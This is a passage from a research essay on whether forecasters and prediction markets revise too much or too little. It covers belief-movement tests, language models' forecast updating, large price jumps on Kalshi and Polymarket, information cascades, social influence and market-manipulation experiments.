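Both findings can be true because the simulation is sensitive only to the net distance between a person's first and last forecasts. Multiplying every revision by 1.3 multiplies that distance by 1.3, whatever detours the person took. The forecaster who went from 25% to 45% to 9% had a net fall of 16 points. Her belief movement was 0.17, but it would have been only 0.03 if she had gone straight from 25% to 9%. The excess-movement test includes the extra movement from this detour, but the simulation does not.

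Detours need at least two revisions, and the average person in both datasets revised only about once per question. A first forecast that is too extreme can produce the same combination of results with a single revision. Suppose someone starts at 90% on an event whose true chance is 60%, and later moves to 70%:

- **Movement:** The revision adds 0.04, and the final step to 0% or 100% adds 0.25 on average, for a total of 0.29. Her uncertainty at the start was only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so she moves over three times as much as expected.
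- **Accuracy:** At 70% she expects a Brier score of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale. At 60% it would be 0.24, so she should have revised further.

An overconfident forecaster moves too much because her correction runs towards 50%. A starting error of ten points near 50% barely affects the ratio, but a badly overconfident start raises it a lot. The excess movement in the tournament doesn't come only from the last step, when the outcome becomes known. When Augenblick and Rabin leave that step out, the ratio rises from 1.20 to 1.32.

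Neither study measures how much of the excess comes from overconfident starts and how much from detours. Because most people rarely revised, overconfident starts probably matter more for the typical forecaster, but a minority who revised many times could account for much of the total excess.

### How language models revise

Researchers have run similar tests on language models, where they can control what the forecaster reads. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) built a test called EvolveCast from 1,613 pairs, each with a Metaculus question and a news item. Each model forecast the question before and after seeing the news. They then compared the change in the model's forecast with the change in the Metaculus community forecast over the same period.

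The models moved too little by this standard and often got the direction wrong. When they stated probabilities, the direction of their change (up, down or none) matched the crowd's in only 22–35% of cases. When Yuan and colleagues asked only which way the news should push the forecast, the best model was right 49% of the time. The two larger reasoning models agreed with the crowd less when given all the news since the question opened instead of only the latest item.

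These results have several weaknesses. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and much weaker than the leading models of 2026. They stated their confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, so they couldn't express a change of three percentage points. The test also treats the crowd's change as correct. If the crowd overreacted to a headline, a model that sensibly kept its forecast would look unresponsive.

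He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested the martingale property directly instead of relying on a crowd. They used a second model to estimate the probability implied by each step of a model's written reasoning, then checked whether the starting probability predicted the next change, which it shouldn't for a rational forecaster. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher starting probabilities went with larger upward changes, so the models tended to reinforce their first view as they reasoned. On forecasting questions, set-ups that violated the martingale property more also had worse Brier scores. But the models received no new evidence between steps, so the study shows the effect of longer reasoning and provides little evidence about how models respond to news.

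*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found the opposite bias in biochemical optimisation tasks, where results arrive in batches. Using belief movement, it reports that every reasoning model tested overreacted to new data, on every dataset and with every style of prompt. This need not conflict with EvolveCast, because a model may well treat experimental measurements differently from a paragraph of news.

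Stronger models look more like the human forecasters. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replayed the news from January to March 2026 one day at a time and let AI agents revise their forecasts on 330 questions. GPT 5.5 made the best forecasts on the first day and kept improving. DeepSeek V4 Pro started badly, revised almost every forecast, and improved substantially. GLM 5.1 made the fewest revisions and did poorly. GPT 5.5 followed the Polymarket price with a delay in a market on Nepal's next prime minister, but moved before the market on the Super Bowl. These two examples don't show whether the model is slow in general.

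In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) had four language models forecast 150 Polymarket and Kalshi questions every two days, using search results stored while the questions were open. All four were less accurate than the market. Letting a model keep its previous forecast and notes mainly made its forecasts steadier. Changing the search service that supplied the evidence altered the Brier score by up to 0.043, more than the gap between the best and worst models. Some of the movement in a model's forecasts therefore probably comes from which pages it happens to retrieve, and a model with no memory has no earlier forecast or notes to weigh them against.

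### Why a crowd may behave differently

These findings do not apply directly to a community forecast. In the tournaments, people who habitually made large revisions were less accurate than others who answered the same questions. That doesn't show that any particular large revision was a mistake, and the simulation suggests that most were worth making. To make the same comparison between crowds, we would need many crowds forecasting the same questions.

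Combining forecasts also reduces errors that differ from person to person. A random error with a standard deviation of 13 points in each forecast adds about 0.034 to a person's movement at every step. Averaging 100 people with independent errors cuts this to about 0.0003. If all 100 overreact to the same headline, averaging does not reduce that shared overreaction.

A crowd can also move too little even when its members respond correctly. If only ten of 100 forecasters notice some news, an unweighted median may barely change, however far those ten move. Economists have found that individual and consensus forecasts can err in opposite directions for related reasons. A community forecast can also swing without anyone revising, as when old forecasts expire on Metaculus. Atanasov and colleagues add that people who copy earlier forecasters may cause a crowd to overreact even if no individual does.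 Their participants couldn't see each other's forecasts, so the data can't show how often this happens.

The little direct evidence suggests that combining forecasts reduces excess movement. Augenblick and Rabin found a ratio of 1.046 for sports prices on Betfair, and 1.012 after removing very small trades, compared with 1.20 for the individuals in the tournament. They take this as a hint that markets dampen individuals' excess movement. But the comparison is loose, because people betting during a football match and volunteers forecasting geopolitics over several months are different groups who see different evidence.

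## Do large jumps on prediction platforms reverse?

Augenblick and Rabin found that sports prices on Betfair move almost exactly as much in total as theory requires. But errors in opposite directions can cancel out in that total. Prices may move too much early in a match, when a goal is weak evidence about the result, and too little near the end, when a goal almost settles it.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news in sports betting, stock options and experiments. Their explanation is that people usually know whether a piece of news should raise or lower their forecast, but not by how much, so they treat its strength as closer to average than it is.

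### Weak and strong evidence

In the simplest experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards at random. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had the reverse. Each of 500 participants learned the make-up of both decks, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that it came from the green one. If spades make up 55% of the green deck and 45% of the purple one, seeing a spade justifies raising the estimate from 50% to 55%.

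Augenblick and colleagues measure a card's strength, S, by how far it should shift the log-odds. Participants behaved as if the strength were about 0.88 × S^0.76. Applied to cards of different strengths, this formula gives the following average forecasts:

| Forecast the card justifies | 51% | 55% | 64% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast people typically give | 52% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 83% | 88% |

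The weakest cards moved people about twice as far as they should have, an error of only about a point. By the formula, a weak card moves people at most about 1.5 points too far, while a strong one can leave them seven points short. So a single piece of weak news doesn't cause a large jump that later reverses. The overreaction builds up over many small changes, each slightly too big. A large jump on strong news should, if anything, continue.

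Earlier laboratory studies mostly reported underreaction, probably because they used strong evidence. In a survey of 21 papers with this kind of experiment, no single draw justified a forecast below 60%.

Augenblick and colleagues repeated the test with 500 basketball fans, who are more used to judging games than card odds. At some point in a quarter, the fans were told a team's chance of winning, then re-estimated it after each of the next four possessions. Compared with a calculator based on past games, they gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight they should have, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds.

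The betting data covered over five million transactions on about 260,000 sporting events. Early in an event, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty warranted, and towards the end they moved too little. Options on the S&P 500 share index showed the same pattern over roughly twenty years. Until a few weeks before an option expired, each day's news reduced uncertainty very little, yet the implied probabilities kept moving back and forth. In the last two weeks, they moved no more than they should have, and sometimes less. Over an option's whole life, they moved too much in total.

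The market evidence is less direct than the experiments because nobody can observe how strong each day's news was. Augenblick and colleagues used the time left as a stand-in, and they accept that other biases could also cause excess movement. Base-rate neglect is one possibility. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) propose a related explanation, that people first reduce a complicated problem to its most noticeable features and then weigh the evidence imprecisely. People in their experiment also overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence.

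### Strong evidence on Kalshi and Polymarket

Kalshi's basketball prices respond to strong evidence in the right direction but too slowly. *When Do Markets Fully Process Public Information?* (Angelini and De Angelis, 2026) matched minute-by-minute prices for 1,438 NBA games with records of every play, and estimated each team's chance of winning from the pre-game price and the state of the game. When that estimate rose ten percentage points within a minute, the price rose about 6.4 points in the same minute and kept rising over the next several minutes.

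The drift in prices after the immediate response is better evidence of underreaction than the size of that response. Errors in the estimated chances would make the immediate response look too small even if prices were perfect, but they wouldn't make prices drift afterwards. The drift was largest when a striking event, such as a three-point shot or a change of lead, happened in a market with little trading. Traders couldn't easily profit from the drift because the gap between the bid and the ask used up the gain. But Angelini and De Angelis cite a study by Croxson and Reade that found prices adjusted quickly and fully to football goals scored just before half-time.

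Election counts allow a similar test over hours. Before Brazil's presidential runoff on 25 October 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket gave Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva about an 18% chance of beating Flávio Bolsonaro. Lula won by 3.6 points. Coelho's *Reading the Count* (2026) reconstructs which votes were public at each minute of the night and compares them with every trade.

A Brazilian website, Arvor, was publishing a live projection that compared each municipality's votes with its first-round votes at the same stage of the count. At 19:15, with 1.6% of polling sections counted, the projection implied a 99.8% chance of a Lula win. The markets didn't reach 90% until 20:24, with 46% counted. Coelho calculates that market prices implied almost four times as much uncertainty about the final margin as the projection did. Between 19:06 and 20:24, people bought Lula contracts on Kalshi at an average of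 78 cents.

Whether 78 cents was too low a price depends on how much a trader should have trusted the projection, which had no track record. Coelho also built a projection with error margins taken from the 2018 runoff, when first-round votes were a poorer guide. The markets implied only about twice as much uncertainty as that projection. A cruder method assumes that each state's remaining votes will split like those already counted. It reached 90% twelve minutes after the markets did, and by its estimates the buyers had no expected profit.

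In the first round, three weeks earlier, the same markets passed 90% for the eventual leader about an hour before Coelho's own projection did. They also kept pace with the count on election nights in Romania and Peru. The runoff night is consistent with underreaction to strong evidence, but Coelho notes that a single night can't test that theory. In the runoff, a price also went from under 20% to almost 100% within days, and the final price was right.

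The odds also reversed in the 2024 US election. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that a week before the election, Polymarket gave Donald Trump a 27.7% chance of winning the popular vote. By the contract's last day, the price was 99.7%. Neither contract shows that the earlier price was miscalibrated, since events with an 18% or 28% chance should sometimes happen.

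### The 2024 US presidential election

The best-known evidence that prices on these platforms reverse comes from Clinton and Huang's *Prediction Markets?* (2025). They studied more than 2,500 political markets on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. Their main result was that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket.

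The price of a yes-or-no contract beats chance if it is on the correct side of 50%, so the share of prices that beat chance measures how often the favourite won, not calibration. If every contract on an exchange traded at 67 cents and 67% of them paid out, the exchange would be perfectly calibrated and would score 67%. An exchange where every contract traded at 60 cents and all of them paid out would score 100% despite being badly calibrated.

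The scores also depend on which questions an exchange lists. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) explains that Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many niche markets, such as whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. These were the least accurate. After Clinton and Huang accounted for the type of market, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, although PredictIt was still more accurate than both.

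In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman objected that calibration is the true measure of accuracy and that Kalshi's is almost perfect. He was right about the measure, but Le found that political prices on Kalshi are far from calibrated. Clinton replied that accuracy mattered less than the fact that prices for the same outcome differed between exchanges and that their daily changes were largely unrelated. To him, this suggested that traders were reacting to each other more than to political news.

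Clinton and Huang also found that price changes on consecutive days were weakly or negatively correlated. Negative correlation is a sign of overreaction. DL News reports that 58% of Polymarket's national presidential markets showed negative correlation, and that a price spike typically reversed the next day.

The 58% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. If prices were a perfect martingale, about half of the markets would still show a negative correlation by chance. The usual estimate also subtracts each market's average change, which biases the correlation slightly downwards. With five weeks of daily prices, this bias would raise the share of negative markets to roughly 57%. The figure would be striking only if every market it counted had a correlation too negative to be chance. A negative correlation also needn't mean that most of a spike disappears. At a correlation of −0.2, a ten-point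 rise precedes an average fall of about two points.

Some reversal would also occur even if nobody changed their opinion. If one day's last trade is a purchase at the ask and the next day's is a sale at the bid, the recorded price falls and will probably rise again.

By contrast, *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices tracked each other closely once Kalshi listed its contracts in October 2024. Polymarket's Trump price averaged 59.5%, 2.4 points above Kalshi's, while one trader was building a very large position on Polymarket. This is compatible with Clinton and Huang's result, because two prices can stay within a few points of each other for a month while their daily changes, which are small and noisy, hardly correlate.

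The same study found a clearer reversal in Silver Bulletin's statistical model, which isn't a market. The model's probability of a Trump win drifted up for two weeks and then drifted back. No market price or competing model did the same. The study attributes the drift to the model's adjustment for the boost that candidates usually get from party conventions.

### Three shocks in the summer of 2024

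Daily correlations average over large and small changes. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *Political Shocks and Price Discovery in Prediction Markets*, looked at individual jumps instead. They used Polymarket's trading records to follow the price of a Trump win from two hours before each of three events to four hours after.

| Event | Largest change in Trump's price | Change after four hours |
|---|---|---|
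| Biden–Trump debate, late June | +11 cents | +2 cents |
| Assassination attempt on Trump, 13 July | +11 cents | Most of the rise remained |
| Biden's withdrawal, 21 July | −4 cents | −2 cents |

The debate and the assassination attempt caused jumps of the same size, but only the debate jump reversed. Tsang and Yang tested for reversals with a variance ratio, which divides the variance of half-hour price changes by six times the variance of five-minute changes. The ratio is 1 if successive changes are uncorrelated, above 1 if they tend to continue, and below 1 if they tend to reverse. It reached 1.84 in the hour after the assassination attempt, so prices kept rising for a while before they settled. It never exceeded 0.49 after Biden's withdrawal, when trading was very heavy in both directions and the price barely moved overall.

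The price of a Trump win was too high at its peak after the debate. Tsang and Yang think that much of the jump was temporary buying pressure. People who stood to lose from a Trump win were especially likely to trade after the debate and to switch sides, and almost everyone was buying at first. Another possible explanation is that traders realised a bad night for Biden made it more likely that the Democrats would replace him, which limited the benefit to Trump. The price of a Biden win fell sharply after the debate, and the price of a Harris win began rising well before Biden withdrew.

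Four hours is a short window. Elon Musk also endorsed Trump 34 minutes after the shooting, so part of the lasting rise may reflect his endorsement. Tsang and Yang chose the events for their prominence, and three are too few to estimate what share of jumps reverse. But these events do show that you can't tell from a jump's size whether it will last.

### How much movement is normal?

Some large changes in price aren't jumps at all, in the sense of needing an explanation. Xi, Moallemi and colleagues (2026), in *Volatility in Prediction Markets*, give a formula for how much a price should typically move, based on the fact that a contract has to reach 0 or 1 by its deadline. If uncertainty falls steadily over the time left, the variance of the next change is

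p(1 − p) × (length of the period ÷ time left).

At the start, the variance over the whole life of the contract is p(1 − p), which is also the expected movement in Augenblick and Rabin's result. The formula gives the following standard deviations, in percentage points:

| Time left | 50% contract, one day | 50% contract, one week | 90% contract, one day | 90% contract, one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
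| One year | 3 | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 90 days | 5 | 14 | 3 | 8 |
| 30 days | 9 | 24 | 5 | 14 |

A 50% contract with a month to go could therefore move 24 points in a week without anything unusual happening. The same move with a year to go would be more than three standard deviations.

Xi and colleagues added a second term for trading volume and the gap between bid and ask prices, then tested the model on about 6.8 million hourly Kalshi prices that they hadn't used to fit it. It predicted the range of the next price 15% better than GARCH, a standard method for forecasting stock volatility. Prices moved most near 50% and near the deadline, as the formula implies.

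Steady learning describes economic questions better than sports, where prices jump at particular moments. It also fits elections poorly, because so much of the uncertainty disappears on election night. Before then, normal movement should be smaller than in the table. Trump's contract stood at about 62% before the debate, with just over four months left. For a contract like that, the formula gives a typical four-hour change of 1.7 points. The 11-cent jump was over six times that, so it was clearly a reaction to something.

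The model assumes that prices are a martingale, so its success shows that Kalshi prices move by about the expected amount at each stage. It doesn't test whether one move predicts the next.

*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) found 44,976 jumps of five points or more across 9,590 Polymarket markets in 2024 and 2025. The count includes only moves with heavy trading in one direction and leaves out the last 48 hours before a market resolved. In the days after a jump, news articles quoted the market's odds about 33% more often than usual. Ibrahim and Zaki didn't measure how many of the jumps reversed, but their result means that newspaper readers are more likely than regular users of the site to see a price that has just jumped.

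### Judging a jump as it happens

Nechepurenko (2026), in *The Signal Credibility Index for Prediction Markets*, proposes a score from 0 to 1 for how seriously outsiders should take a jump. It multiplies three quantities:

credibility = persistence × one-sidedness × breadth.

Persistence is the net change in log-odds divided by the sum of the absolute changes along the way. A price that goes straight from 62 to 73 cents has a persistence of 1. If it then falls back to 64, as in the debate, its persistence drops to about 0.09. One-sidedness is high when nearly everyone is buying or nearly everyone is selling, and breadth is high when many traders contribute to the change rather than a few.

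Nechepurenko tested the index on simulated markets. It was very good at separating informed trading from temporary pressure and from disagreement, but the simulations were built around the same three quantities. He then simulated five harder cases, and the index misjudged two of them. It usually rejected jumps caused by a few large, informed traders, and it accepted 83% of the jumps in which a manipulator spread trades over about a hundred accounts.

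When Nechepurenko fitted a statistical model to all eight simulated cases, concentrated trading was evidence that a jump was informed, whereas the index treats it as evidence against. He defends the index as a measure of whether the public has reason to trust a move, which can differ from whether the move is correct. To judge calibration, we need to know whether the move is correct. He describes his application of the index to the three shocks of 2024 as illustrative, so the index hasn't been validated on real jumps.

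Persistence also takes time to measure. In the simulations, the index did better with four hours of data than with one. After four hours, though, much of a reversal like the one after the debate has already happened, so the index adds little to what the chart shows.

### Is the forecast after a jump better than the one before?

A jump can overshoot and still improve the forecast. Suppose a price jumps from p to q, and the correct probability given the news is r. The expected Brier score of a forecast f is (f − r)² + r(1 − r), so whichever of p and q is closer to r does better. The new price is therefore better than the old one if r is more than halfway from p to q.

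If we treat the price four hours later as correct, the price before the debate was two cents off and the peak was nine cents off. Ignoring the jump would therefore have given a better forecast than following it, but the opposite was true after the assassination attempt.

Angelini and De Angelis compared Kalshi's basketball prices 24 hours before a game with those just before it started. The later prices were more accurate on average, and the change between them strongly predicted who won. The comparison includes price changes of every size, and most were probably modest, so it doesn't show whether unusually large changes also made prices more accurate.

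Large changes in political prices may not go far enough, because these prices tend to be too close to 50%. At the slope that Le estimated for Kalshi contracts between two days and a month from settlement, a price that jumps from 40% to 60% should have gone from 32% to 68%. But Le's estimate pools all trades, so it would apply to contracts that have just jumped only if their prices were as much too close to 50% as the rest. A crowd can be calibrated overall and still overshoot on the questions that moved.

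Compressed prices don't contradict the excess movement that Augenblick and colleagues found far from resolution, since base-rate neglect produces both.

All of this platform evidence comes from real-money markets. Metaculus and Manifold publish enough forecast history for anyone to run the same comparison on them. An analyst would choose a threshold, such as ten points in a week, find every change that exceeds it, and score the forecasts just before and just after each change against the outcomes. The rule for selecting changes has to use only information available at the time.

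Questions whose forecasts jump can score worse than other questions even when every forecast is correct, so comparing the two groups' scores would be a mistake. In the earlier example of a ten-week question, the correct starting forecast is 40%. If the event happens, the forecast jumps to 100% and the starting forecast scores 0.36 (lower is better). If it doesn't, the forecast declines gently and the starting forecast scores 0.16.

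## Can a crowd's forecast swing without new information?

A community forecast can swing even when nobody has learned anything new about the event. Forecasters may copy each other, or different people may start taking part. In a prediction market, one person with enough money can move the price.

### Information cascades

People who can see what others chose before them sometimes do best by ignoring their own information. Economists call this an information cascade. Abhijit Banerjee described it in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch separately. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a sequence of choices like this one. An event has even odds, and Ann, Bob and Carol say in turn whether it will happen. Each has a private clue that is right 70% of the time, and each hears the earlier answers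 but not the clues behind them.

- Ann has only her own clue. It points to Yes, so she says Yes.
- Bob can tell what Ann's clue was. If his clue also points to Yes, he agrees. If it points to No, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he says Yes.
- Carol has heard two Yeses. Ann's clue certainly pointed to Yes and Bob's probably did, which makes the chance of Yes 75%. If Carol's own clue points to No, the chance falls only to 57%, so she still says Yes.

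Everyone after Carol knows she would have said Yes whatever her clue was, so they learn nothing from her answer. They are in the same position she was, so they all say Yes too. In a long sequence of this kind, the thousandth person is right about 75% of the time, while someone who could see all thousand clues would almost never be wrong.

The agreement of a thousand people then rests on little more than one person's clue, so it is easily reversed. If someone publishes a single clue pointing to No, even one no better than Carol's, the next person whose own clue points to No will say No, and the whole crowd may reverse. The mere possibility that the right answer has changed can also reverse the crowd. In one of Bikhchandani and colleagues' examples, the right answer has a 5% chance of changing after a hundred people have chosen, and the crowd switches sides more than 9% of the time.

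Cascades need choices coarse enough to hide what people know. If Ann gave a probability, she would say 70%. Bob would then say 84% or 50%, depending on his own clue, and Carol could work out both clues. Forecasts are therefore much less prone to cascades when people give probabilities than when they answer Yes or No in turn.

Rounding brings some of the problem back. Suppose 100 people each have a clue that is right 54% of the time, and all of them round their forecasts to the nearest ten points. Everyone enters 50%, although the clues together would typically justify about 78% if the event is going to happen. If someone later combines the clues, the forecast will jump without any new evidence, because the old forecast reflected none of them.

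### Protecting a reputation

Professionals have another reason to copy, which the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein described in 1990. In their model, able managers tend to see the same evidence because it reflects something real, while poor managers see only noise. Nobody, including the managers themselves, knows who is able. When two managers disagree, their employer suspects that at least one of them is poor. The second to speak may therefore do better by repeating the first one's view, even when her own evidence contradicts it. If both are wrong, the employer is more likely to blame bad luck than if she had been wrong alone.

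This should matter more to experts who forecast under their own names than to pseudonymous website users. It could lead a panel of experts to hold the same position longer than their private views justify, then move together once a respected colleague moves. The panel's forecast would jump even though most members' private opinions had changed gradually or not at all.

### Anchoring on the displayed forecast

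Forecasters can often see the community forecast before they enter their own. Treating it as evidence is reasonable because it summarises what other people know, but forecasters can misread it or give it too much weight.

If forecasters stay too close to the displayed number, the crowd's forecast responds slowly to news. Suppose the community forecast is 40%, news arrives that justifies 60%, and everyone enters the midpoint between the displayed number and their own view. The forecast goes to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. An observer would see the forecast keep rising after the news and might wrongly conclude that more news was arriving.

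A crowd's forecast moves too far when forecasters count the same news twice. Suppose a report justifies raising a forecast from 50% to 60%. Forecasters who have read the report see that the community forecast has already risen to 60%, treat this as separate evidence, and raise their forecasts to 69%. If they look again and make the same mistake, they go to 77%, which is 17 points higher than the report justifies, without any new information.

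### Experiments on social influence

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested how people respond to a group's average. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Everyone answered each question five times in a row and earned money for each answer within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, the students saw nothing for two questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's answers for the other two.

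Seeing other people's answers brought the students' estimates much closer together, but it didn't significantly reduce the group's error. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, and the students became more confident.

The students benefited on average. The average squared error of a group's members equals the squared error of their average plus the variance of their answers. If the variance falls while the error of the average stays the same, the members' average squared error must have fallen too. The harm is to outsiders, who may take close agreement as a sign that the answer is reliable.

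Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that the group's estimate can improve too. They randomly assigned people to answer alone, in a decentralised network where everyone had the same number of connections, or in a centralised network where one person had far more connections than the rest. Groups became more accurate in the decentralised networks and less accurate in the centralised ones.

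The improvement happens because people who start closer to the truth tend to revise less. Suppose the true answer is 100, one person guesses 110 and another guesses 190. If the first moves a tenth of the way towards the second, and the second moves halfway towards the first, their guesses become 118 and 150, and their average falls from 150 to 134. In a centralised network, the group moves towards whoever is in the centre, and that person is usually no better informed than anyone else.

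By this reasoning, the Zurich groups should have improved, since every student saw the same information about the others. Their error fell slightly, most of all when they saw the average. Lorenz and colleagues attribute this to their questions, on which most students guessed too low but a few very high guesses raised the average, which then pulled the low guesses up towards the truth. On the murder question, the correct answer was 198, the median first guess was 170, and the average was 838. With only 24 sets of group answers per condition, the experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest improvement.

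In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four such experiments with 2,885 participants. They found that decentralised networks did better when first guesses were spread fairly evenly, and centralised ones did better when a few guesses were wildly high. A wild guess distorts a simple average, but the person who made it is unlikely to be at the centre of a centralised network.

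Probabilities can't exceed 100%, and outliers barely affect a median, so equal influence probably suits community forecasts better. Metaculus, however, gives newer forecasts more weight in its median. If later forecasters look at the displayed number first, a few recent arrivals can affect everyone who follows. None of these experiments asked for probabilities of future events, though, so they show only that this could happen.

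### Newcomers and thin markets

A news story may bring a group of new forecasters to a question at once. Suppose 100 people on Metaculus have entered forecasts between 35% and 45%, and then 15 newcomers enter 70%. Under Metaculus's weights, the newcomers have about 55% of the total weight, so the Community Prediction jumps to 70%. An unweighted median would stay at or below 45%.

The jump improves the forecast if the newcomers know something the others don't. If they have only read a headline about news that the first hundred had already taken into account, the jump is an error, and it will last until enough of the earlier forecasters re-enter their old numbers or the newcomers' forecasts expire.

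A few traders can also push a price in the wrong direction without any news. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) studied 6,150 Manifold markets in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a thesis draft by Friday. The median market had nine traders besides its creator. Prices weren't too high when the markets opened, but they were within a day of trading, even in markets where the creator never traded. The events happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points in markets about outside events. Most of the correction came late, and the creators' own trades accounted for 38% of the eventual movement towards the outcome.

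Large markets can be thin early on. Nechepurenko reports in *Price as Focal Point* (2026) that the price effect of a given amount of buying fell more than tenfold over the ten months of trading on Polymarket's 2024 presidential market.

### The French trader

Even a busy market may depend on a few people. According to *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026), 1% of Polymarket's accounts provide 79.2% of the participating capital. In October 2024, a French trader calling himself Théo was buying Trump contracts there on such a scale that observers questioned who he was and what he wanted, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *A French whale has bet $45 million on a Trump win*. A week later, Quiroz-Gutierrez put the bets at about $30 million and quoted Théo as saying he only wanted to make money.

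Trump won, and Théo made money on his bets. Estimates of his profit rose as analysts linked more accounts to him, from about $40 million on four accounts (Fortune, 2024) to about $85 million on eleven (Entrepreneur).

Théo seems to have had some information of his own. The Block reports that he had noticed Trump doing better in polls that asked people how their neighbours would vote than in ordinary polls. He then commissioned his own poll. According to an article reposted by Grey Swan Fraternity, he had bet $30 million before commissioning it, and he raised his stake to about $80 million after seeing the results at the end of October. His first purchases therefore reflected a different reading of public polls, and the later ones also reflected a poll that nobody else had seen. Other people saw the price rise with no news to explain it.

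His effect on the price was probably modest. Polymarket's Trump price was only slightly above Kalshi's while he was buying, although the gap would understate his effect if Kalshi's traders were following Polymarket. His win doesn't show that the higher price was right, because he would have won half the time even if the race had been a coin toss.

Large traders may make prices more accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* argues that casual traders often bet according to their politics, and that heavy traders without this bias can correct the price. PredictIt's $850 limit on each trader's stake prevents this correction. In the last month of the campaign, PredictIt's Trump price averaged 53%, compared with 57–60% on exchanges without such a limit, and its Brier score was worse. But these prices all concern one election, which Trump won, so the exchanges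 with the highest Trump prices were bound to score best.

A trader who wanted news coverage rather than profit could spend much less than Théo did. Ibrahim and Zaki estimated the cost of moving a Polymarket price by five points and divided it by the chance that the news media would then quote the market. The result was $0.7–1.0 million for both obscure and prominent markets, because obscure markets are cheaper to move but journalists rarely quote them.

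### Random trades on Manifold

We can't tell from Théo's case where the price would have been without him. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, answered that question for smaller trades with an experiment on 817 Manifold markets. In each market, they randomly chose to raise the price five points by buying Yes, lower it five points by buying No, or do nothing. Each bet cost at most about $2 and contained no information, because its direction was random.

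At first, the markets in the Yes group were ten points above those in the No group. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders therefore closed about a quarter of the gap in the first week and less than half of it in two months.

Rasooly and Rozzi explain this with a model in which traders treat the price itself as evidence, so a random purchase changes what they believe. The results fit this model. Prices reverted by 47% within a week when the same question was also on Metaculus, where traders could check another estimate, and by 23% when it wasn't. Only about 9% of the markets had a match on Metaculus, so the difference could be due to chance. Prices also reverted faster in markets with more traders.

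The experiment covered only markets that were cheap to move, with an average of 27 traders each. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated it on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency exchangeable for dollars. They moved prices by four points and again found that the change only partly reversed. By contrast, when the economist Colin Camerer placed and then cancelled bets at racetracks, the effect on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes. Racetrack bettors probably agree more closely about what the odds should be, and a race settles the question quickly.

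Uninformed changes of this size barely reduce accuracy. Moving a correct forecast by five points adds 0.0025 to its expected Brier score, while an uninformed 20-point swing would add 0.04. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that very large changes would be less persistent, because traders would find the new price implausible.

### Do comments turn before prices?

If traders influence each other through discussion, the discussion should change before the price does. Sultan (2026), in *The Conversation Turns First*, tested this on 79 non-political Polymarket markets with active comment threads. A language model labelled each comment as supporting or opposing an outcome. The study defines a "reversal" as the leading outcome losing its lead, and Sultan checked whether comments turned against that outcome before this happened.

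In 23 of the 27 markets with enough data, comments were more hostile to the leader in the day before a reversal than at other times. This comparison used only periods when the price was more than 20 points from 50%, so the hostility wasn't just a sign of a close contest. But the comments did little to help forecast particular reversals. Adding them to a model that used prices and trading data barely changed how well it ranked the risk of a reversal, and most of the model's success came from using how close the price was to 50%.

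The finding doesn't show that comments move prices. Commenters and traders may be reacting to the same news, but commenters may react sooner, or traders may need more evidence before they risk money.

### Forecasters who use the same AI

Forecasters can move together without seeing each other's forecasts if they all consult the same AI model. Suppose 60 people have independent views spread evenly between 20% and 60%, and another 40 enter whatever a popular model outputs. If the model outputs 30%, the unweighted median is 30%. If a new version outputs 50%, the median becomes 50%. The community forecast matches the model's both times, although most forecasters don't use it and nothing relevant has happened.

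Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens. Automated programs trade on these platforms, and Chen and colleagues found that in their Manifold markets, programs made about a fifth of the purchases that didn't come from the market's creator. But a program needn't use a language model, and two that do may use different ones.

### What herding predicts

If a swing comes from herding, forecasts should be close together afterwards, and the community forecast should tend to move back as independent evidence arrives. A narrow spread alone isn't evidence of herding, because decisive news also brings forecasts together. After decisive news, though, later changes in the community forecast should average zero.

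An analyst who scored large swings on resolved questions could also test for herding by checking whether swings that left forecasts closely clustered reversed more often and scored worse than the rest. This would require following each question for months. About 70% of the effect of Rasooly and Rozzi's random trades remained after 30 days, so a swing that lasts a month may still reflect no new information.

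## Do professional forecasters revise too much or too little?

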